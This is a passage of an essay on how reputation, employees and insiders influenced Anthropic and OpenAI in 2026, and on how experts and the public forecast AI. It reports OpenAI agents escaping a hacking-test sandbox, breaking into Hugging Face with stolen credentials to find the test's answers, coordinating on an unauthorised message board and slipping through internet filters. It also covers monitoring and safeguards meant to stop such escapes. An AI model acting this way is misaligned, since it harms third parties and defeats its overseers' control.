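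Reputation comes up throughout Anthropic's list of risk factors. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company on events that could harm its finances and "could adversely affect our reputation and brand". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whichever side wins in court, and could make customers delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Heatmap News' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power, ESG Backlash* (2026) mentions the company's worries about electricity and about environmental and social standards.

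Anthropic's warnings about political backlash, however, mainly concern politicians. In its IPO filing, the company says that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It lists possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The filing does not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel".

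Most Americans want AI companies to be more careful, but Anthropic expects powerful people to punish it for calling for more care, so the political pressure it expects runs against public opinion. A good part of the danger comes from officials whom most voters disagree with on this subject, though an investor who read only the phrase "political backlash" might think the company feared angry voters.

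Listing a risk in a prospectus is weak evidence that it influences the company's decisions. Investors who lose money can sue if a company left out something important, so its lawyers include every risk they can think of. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The company also doesn't have to say how likely each risk is or what it would do to avoid it.

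The length of Anthropic's list of risks proves less than the headlines implied. Mills counts 69,800 words of risks in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. But Meta went public in 2012, and the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that hardly anyone is protesting against, has 50,400. Lawyers seem to write long lists partly because that is now common practice.

Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that a prospectus counts harm to the public only where it might become a cost to shareholders. People who lose their jobs to AI appear in it as a possible source of lawsuits or regulation. Anthropic even treats its honesty about AI's dangers as a risk, telling investors that its statements "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second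 document on the risks to everyone else. That would be more informative about the public's interests, but the company would still decide what to do about them.

Showing that backlash changes what Anthropic does would require an example of a decision the company altered or abandoned because of that risk. The filing contains evidence to the contrary on at least one point. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic has supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expects to continue despite the criticism described in the filing.

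The filing was not a reliable guide to the company's other plans. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would limit how fast its AI advances, so that safety work could keep up, only if the whole industry did the same. On 30 November, five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to agree.

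## Staff, recruits and executives: decisions made on insiders' judgement

Anthropic's executives decided to delay the company's next model without an order from a court, regulator or customer. Executives have to keep the support of the people who build the models, because the company can't carry out its decisions without them. Employees can therefore change a decision without a boycott or a lawsuit.

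### Why staff have power

AI companies compete fiercely for the few people who have trained a frontier model, which is why Google paid so much to bring back two of its chatbot engineers. A senior researcher who resigns may set a project back by months and often joins a competitor, whereas losing one subscriber costs a company very little.

A company can usually cope with one resignation, but if half a team leaves together, there may be nobody left who understands the team's systems. Employees don't want to resign and then find that everyone else has stayed, though. An open letter lets them see how many colleagues agree, and a job offer from elsewhere makes their threat to leave believable.

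Employees also see test results and accidents long before the public does. They can warn their managers, go to a regulator or a journalist, or resign and explain why. Companies have sometimes tried to stop them from speaking out. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms about a week after journalists revealed them, so bad publicity made it easier for insiders to speak.

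Owning shares can also keep people quiet, even without such an agreement. An engineer whose savings are mostly in company stock has a financial reason to stay and to hope that nothing delays the next product.

### Project Maven and the return of Sam Altman

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Most of Google's staff learned about it in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

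The contract was reportedly worth no more than $15 million, so the immediate cost of giving it up was small, though some managers had hoped it would lead to much larger contracts. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google's concession didn't last. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and by May 2026 it had a new Pentagon deal despite the staff letter on military use. In the meantime it had laid off thousands of people, and in 2024 it fired about 50 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Its employees probably felt less secure than in 2018, and its managers were less afraid of losing them.

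OpenAI's staff won a much larger fight in November 2023. On the 17th the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to take the offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

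Many employees trusted Altman and thought the board had explained itself badly. They also had money at stake in an upcoming share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The general public had almost no part in this.

Staff power doesn't always make a company more cautious. At Google, employees stopped a military project that their managers wanted. At OpenAI, employees defeated a board that had a legal duty to humanity rather than investors and existed mainly so that it could overrule executives.

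### What a worried minority can do

Employees who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe can't count on 90% of their colleagues to support them. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers what a much smaller group could achieve. Shlegeris imagines a company in a great hurry where only ten employees are really worried about misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues aims its makers never intended. The company's leaders talk about AI risk but don't take misalignment seriously.

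The ten could collect evidence of the danger to persuade their colleagues, do research on making AI trustworthy, or install safeguards to stop the company's AI from escaping or causing other serious harm. Shlegeris concentrates on safeguards. These would have to use little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%, and cause other teams almost no extra work, because managers would remove anything that slowed people down. The company would keep the group only as long as tolerating it was easier than firing it. Shlegeris still thinks that ten such people could reduce the risk substantially, and wants researchers elsewhere to design safeguards that the ten could adopt.

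Some readers with experience of large technology companies thought this was far too optimistic. One replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone else's work harder, and estimated that the group would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. OpenAI's record supports the doubters. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team, then disbanded the team within a year. Other readers pointed out that a company could keep the ten away from sensitive projects, or stop hiring people like them.

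The argument also suggests that worried employees should stay where they are. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, but not against leaving Anthropic, where plenty of others would do the same work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, disagrees, and on 8 October 2026 he urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

People who favour leaving argue that respected safety researchers make a reckless company look responsible, and that resigning in public gives voters and officials information they need. Those who stay reply that their replacements may care less about safety. Which choice is better probably depends on whether managers listen. The OpenAI testers who felt that an update making ChatGPT more flattering was slightly off couldn't stop its launch, but the company later gave such doubts more weight. The testers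 could not have brought about that change from outside the company. Someone whose warnings have had no effect for years loses much less influence by leaving.

### How recruits spread safety practices

Recruits are outsiders when they choose an employer, so they have to rely largely on its reputation. Amodei thinks their choices can start a "race to the top" that makes the whole industry safer.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how recruits can spread responsible practices between AI companies. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. A researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, Amodei writes, the other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the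 same effect.

If this is right, a company's reputation can affect its rivals' decisions even when the public has never heard of the practice in question. A few thousand people with rare skills hold the opinions that count, and they may not want what most voters want. A researcher might care a great deal about how a company tests its models and very little about how its data centres affect electricity bills. Recruits could also encourage recklessness, if the best of them preferred whichever company moved fastest.

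The strategy Amodei describes flatters Anthropic, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's success pushes other companies to race to build more powerful AI as well as safer AI.

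Anthropic's latest practice is a partial test of Amodei's theory. In September 2026 it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. In November OpenAI began a similar scheme with four research organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The timing fits the theory, but the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry between the two announcements, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government more than to its recruits.

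### The Hugging Face break-in

In 2026 several companies slowed some of their work on new models, which they had rarely done before. Their insiders had started to worry before anything went badly wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* dates the change to April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide if necessary. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic feared that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human supervision.

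OpenAI lost control of a test of how well two of its models could hack, which it was running in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

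The Hugging Face breach was bigger than it first appeared. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The agents did little lasting damage, but insiders now had a real example of something they had mostly argued about in theory.

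### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to limit how fast AI's capabilities advance, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

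The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The employers were therefore on the same side as their staff, and the request was addressed to the US government, whereas the signatories of the Project Maven letter were asking their own employer to give up the project.

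Most employees didn't sign the letter, though the list of names was impressive. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a count from the day of publication, when about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the figures are rough, and they leave out later signatures. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, or been too busy or cautious. The count doesn't show how many employees would resign over the issue.

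Some insiders openly opposed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attacked rival companies on the day Meta's own chief scientist signed. Zuckerberg said their talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta and other companies had also just signed a different letter, in favour of publishing models for anyone to use.

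Outsiders criticised the statement for different reasons. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait for American companies. Others suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless people stop building it, found the wording far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately.

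### OpenAI's first pause

By then, OpenAI had already halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It did so immediately after the Hugging Face incident and let the runs resume one by one under tighter security, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By the end of July, Altman was saying that the break-in had forced the company to pause training.

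On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call "critical". A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Three days later the company said it was pausing parts of its work on Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier company publicly slowed work on a model because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

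On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new safeguards included monitoring the models for dangerous behaviour, which took extra computing power equal to about a fifth of what the models were using.

Anthropic had taken the opposite position a few days earlier. It said in a 186-page report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards described there (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This surprised people who thought of Anthropic as the more cautious company.

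OpenAI may also have been trying to keep its staff. Several leading figures had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave if there were no pause. Freedman thought the effort was sincere, and it could easily have been good for morale as well.

The pause kept Astra from customers only briefly. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described the safeguards under which the company would release it, and the model was on sale within days.

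### Resignation, attention and Amodei's essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving the industry after working at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon argued that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to move fast, that researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be taking such a decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

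Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Newspapers picked up the story within hours. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon's post got 104 million views in about a day. The number of people who read it was far lower, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, but few statements about AI have spread so widely.

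Altman told staff the same week that OpenAI was open to slowing down and might try to arrange a pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this to the viral warnings, the resignations and the security failures. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Astra was so popular that the company had run short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power loses less by training more slowly, because it can use some of the same chips to serve customers.

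Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown within days of Coxon's post. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for a change of mind:

- Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI.
- The Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

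Public opinion was not one of the two. Amodei did write that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate, but presented this as a benefit of slowing down. Amodei also argued that calls for a pause in 2023 had been premature because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, whereas researchers could learn a lot from current ones.

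The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments because competition law might otherwise forbid such an agreement. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

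### The second pause and Anthropic's delay

On 20 September an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in the company's internet filters and contacted a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Although OpenAI considered this less serious than the July break-in, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* confirms. In the same month it decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

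Over the summer, Anthropic disclosed three accidents in which its models reached outside systems during security tests. 北京商报 reports that by late September the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was to pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model, when it learns from a huge amount of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making future models more capable.

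Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But holding back a training run for that long seems to delay dangerous capabilities by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect and got a median delay of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

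The same forecasters expect more from the 14-day wait. They predict that if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. All of these figures depend on a model of a process that nobody has yet observed. But it makes sense that the wait should do more than a single late start, since it applies to every new model.

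### Why the companies slowed down

Insiders may have acted because they changed their minds, because accidents forced them to, or because they were responding to public attention and to investors before selling shares. The dates help distinguish between these explanations.

| Decision | Incident shortly before | Outside pressure shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts risky research runs, July | Hugging Face break-in | None comparable to what came later |
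| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | Same break-in, then signs of Astra's hacking ability | Senator's threat, 10 August |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, 20 September to 1 October | Agent contacts an outside chatbot | Coxon's post, 8 September |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced 30 November | None, according to Amodei | Months of warnings in the news; shares began trading that month |

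Accidents explain OpenAI's decisions best. It halted its riskiest work as soon as it knew about the break-in. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) suggests another cause for the August pause, Senator Bernie Sanders's threat of action against companies that didn't slow down. But Sanders made the threat on 10 August, and Altman had talked about a pause in training before the end of July. The threat could still have affected how long the pause lasted or how prominently OpenAI announced it. The dates can't rule this out, because OpenAI didn't say when the two-week pause began.

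The September pause is harder to explain by the accident alone. OpenAI thought the escape less serious than the one in July, and its alarm had worked, yet it stopped training its best models for 11 days. It may have feared another scandal less than two weeks after Coxon's post. A simpler explanation is that it had adopted stricter rules in August in response to the July accident. Under these rules, staff were expected to stop any activity that set off a serious alarm unless they could quickly show that the alarm was false.

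Anthropic's behaviour fits a change of mind better. In June, weeks before OpenAI revealed the break-in, Anthropic asked for a way to pause because of the AI progress it had seen internally. In mid-August it still said it could go on safely, but about a month later Amodei wanted everyone to slow down. METR published its investigation between the two statements, on 26 August, and Amodei relied on it in the essay. But Coxon's post also came out in that period. Amodei may have been drafting the essay for weeks, or he may have rushed it out because a former employee had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

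The November delay is the clearest case of insiders acting on their own judgement. No accident preceded it, and Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading, too late to help sell them. Reputation could still have contributed, because Amodei had said publicly in September that AI companies must slow down, and Anthropic would have looked insincere if it had then trained its next model on schedule. Public promises can bind a company even when nobody outside it knows what it is about to decide.

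In August both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, but one paused and the other insisted that it had no need to. The coming share sales therefore explain little about these decisions. Investors might have wanted caution, because an accident could ruin a company's value, or speed, because a company could lose customers during a delay.

General public opinion explains even less. It had hardly changed since 2023, and companies had sped up for most of that time. The amount of attention did change in September, but that probably affected what executives said, and when, more than whether they stopped a particular training run.

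That attention also came largely from insiders. Coxon had worked on the models, and Hubinger's agreement made the resignation much harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. If the uproar influenced Altman or Amodei, the public was passing on a judgement first made inside their own companies. Employees who fail to persuade their managers in private can sometimes succeed by going to the press.

### Could they just stop?

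Most insiders reply to Sinofsky that a company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to rivals, who would build the same dangerous systems slightly later. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compared the race to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Amodei adds that a general pause would be undesirable as well as infeasible, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would wait longer for its benefits.

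The events of 2026 weaken this answer a little. Without an agreement, OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic put off a major training run, and both were still among the leading companies in December. They evidently had room to stop for a few weeks. Nobody has tested whether a company could stop for a year, and the argument about competition is much stronger for a pause that long.

Lifland thinks the whole industry should pause its research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks fail. Executives are not close to that position. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though they also wanted limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

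Companies therefore can't rely on insiders' judgement for a single course of action. Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company, had access to much of the same information and largely agreed about the danger, but one resigned and the other stayed to work on the problem.

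## Whether the public or insiders judge AI better

Coxon and Hubinger could agree about the danger and still choose differently, because a decision about AI involves forecasting what a system will be able to do, estimating how much harm it could cause, and judging whether its benefits are worth that risk. Suppose a new model would help chemists find drugs but would also help criminals break into hospital computers. Engineers can test how well it hacks, and security experts can estimate how often criminals would succeed. But people who all accepted an estimate that the model would save 1,000 lives and cause 50 deaths could still disagree about releasing it, especially if the 50 who would die had never agreed to take the risk.

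Expertise helps with forecasts and estimates of danger, because events can prove both wrong. As the dispute over Brent Spar showed, deciding which risks are worth taking depends on what people value, and knowing how a model works gives an engineer no special authority on that.

Most research compares the public with AI experts in general, many of whom work at universities or think tanks. It is good evidence of how much knowledge of AI improves people's judgement of it, but weaker evidence of how working inside OpenAI or Anthropic affects that judgement.

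### Forecasting what AI will do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and climate change, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

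Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

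The experts' lead on AI may be partly luck. Experts seem to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to advance fast. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

The public did much worse than the tournament's participants. The Institute questioned a sample of educated people outside the tournament, and their typical score would have placed them around the bottom 3% of participants. But individual experts and superforecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason for a company to ask many people before trusting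 one confident executive.

Since June 2025 the Institute has also run a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the forecasts of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Of the 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant faster AI progress, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% and more in 21%. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 87% in 2026, though on a corrected version of the test.

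Other forecasts from the panel also look too slow. The figures below come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | Similar | Similar | AI helped to solve two in 2026 |
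| Year AI completes software tasks that take an expert 8 hours, four times out of five | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | About 3 hours in May 2026 |
| Year AI beats superforecasters at prediction | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Roughly level by July 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved before 2026. In September, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Expertise made almost no difference to forecasts about AI solving these problems. Some people who gave low figures were considering the prize committee's wait of at least two years before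 paying, so their forecasts were not only about AI's ability.

The software figure comes from METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. If that rate held for this measure, AI would have passed eight hours around the end of October 2026, well before any group's median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems predicted about as accurately as superforecasters, but not clearly better.

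These results may make people who expect fast progress look more accurate than they are, because forecasts are easiest to score on tests with clear answers, and AI improves fastest on those tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that AI's abilities are becoming harder to measure. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. People who thought AI would struggle with open-ended work may still be right.

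Forecasters have also done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that predictions for that year were mostly close, except on a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Many respondents had apparently assumed that companies would keep quiet about high scores to avoid scrutiny, so part of their error was about the companies' behaviour rather than the technology.

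The heads of AI companies have tended to err in the opposite direction, expecting progress too soon. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025, which was too early. One expert on the panel called Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months "a fantastic dud". That forecast looks better now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but it was still early. The industry professionals on the panel gave much the same answers as economists and academics, so not everyone who works in AI seems to share the leaders' tendency.

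Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's importance in 2040 the most, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. A company that waits for the public to notice a change in what AI can do could be very late to respond.

### Estimating the danger

The psychologist Paul Slovic explained in *Perception of Risk* (1987) why experts and lay people disagree about danger even when they accept the same facts. In one study he described, people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. Lay people also believed that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they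 still considered it very risky.

Lay people were responding to things that a death count leaves out. They worried more about a hazard if they dreaded it, usually because it might kill many people at once and they couldn't control it. They also worried more if it was new and poorly understood, or if other people had imposed it on them. Slovic thought public attitudes contained wisdom as well as error, since it is reasonable to care whether victims chose a risk and whether they benefited from it.

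AI has most of the qualities that worry lay people. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center agreed that people could choose not to buy a smartphone but can't opt out of AI if it replaces them at work. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who thought AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally most strongly preferred safety.

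The experts' method of counting deaths works poorly for AI. Decades of accident records show how dangerous cars are, but most of the harm people fear from AI would come from events that have never happened. AI experts therefore have to rely on argument and judgement much more than road safety experts do.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work, that experts still deserve more trust. He thinks lay people usually disagree with experts because they make mistakes, and only sometimes because they have richer values. They think a danger is common if they can easily remember an example. When they picture a vivid disaster, they stop asking how likely it is. They also overlook the risks of the alternative, as when a country closes nuclear plants and burns more coal. Fear then spreads because people take each other's alarm as evidence. Sunstein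 wants governments to respect the public's values but to rely on specialists for the facts and to compare costs with benefits.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, replied with Slovic and two other colleagues in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argued that people's values shape what they believe about the facts. Someone who prizes free enterprise has a motive to doubt that industry pollutes, because pollution would justify restrictions on business, while someone who distrusts big business has a motive to believe it. A government that dismissed such beliefs as mistakes would also dismiss the values behind them. Experts' beliefs may also reflect their values or employers. In a 1992 study Slovic co-wrote, industry toxicologists thought chemicals were safer than university toxicologists did.

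The public expects fewer AI disasters than experts do, which is evidence against the view that lay people are prone to panic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which respondents estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. A company that followed Sunstein's advice and trusted the experts would have to take this danger more seriously than the public does.

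Lundgren and Tallberg found no sign that ideology affected how people wanted governments to regulate AI, although Kahan's theory implies a split between left and right. A split could still emerge, since American Democrats and Republicans have begun to diverge in how much they trust AI companies.

Nobody has a track record that qualifies them to estimate the worst outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Institute hoped to learn whom to believe by checking who had been more accurate on short-term questions, but it found no relationship between people's accuracy and their views on these larger risks.

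Experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to progress. The 2026 survey asked them how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if progress was slow up to 2030 and 10% if it was rapid. The same experts have often expected slower progress than occurred, so by their own reasoning their overall estimates of the danger may have been too low.

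### Where experts and the public differ

In 2025 Pew Research Center published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Pew found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Wiblin reports, also from Pew's research, that 56% of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned that people would lose their jobs to AI, and that about half of the experts but only 13% of the public were willing to trust AI with important decisions.

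Greater knowledge can't explain all of this. Even among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Experts are also likelier than most people to gain from AI. Someone who earns a high salary from AI and a translator who is losing work to it may honestly disagree about whether it will be good for everybody, and each knows something about its effects that the other doesn't.

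The experts were probably further from the truth than the public about how often Americans interact with AI. Nearly 80% of them thought Americans do so several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. People don't always notice when they are using AI, as Yam pointed out, so 27% is probably too low. Still, experts who overestimate how often people interact with AI may assume that people accept it more than they do.

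Experts and the public did agree about regulation. In Pew's surveys, 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. An executive who resists regulation therefore can't assume that AI experts agree.

The later surveys show a smaller gap between experts and the public. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and 42% of its public panel expected AI's effect on the country to be positive. Experts were far more hopeful that AI would make people better at solving problems. But the two groups were similarly pessimistic about relationships, with 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful ones.

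### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

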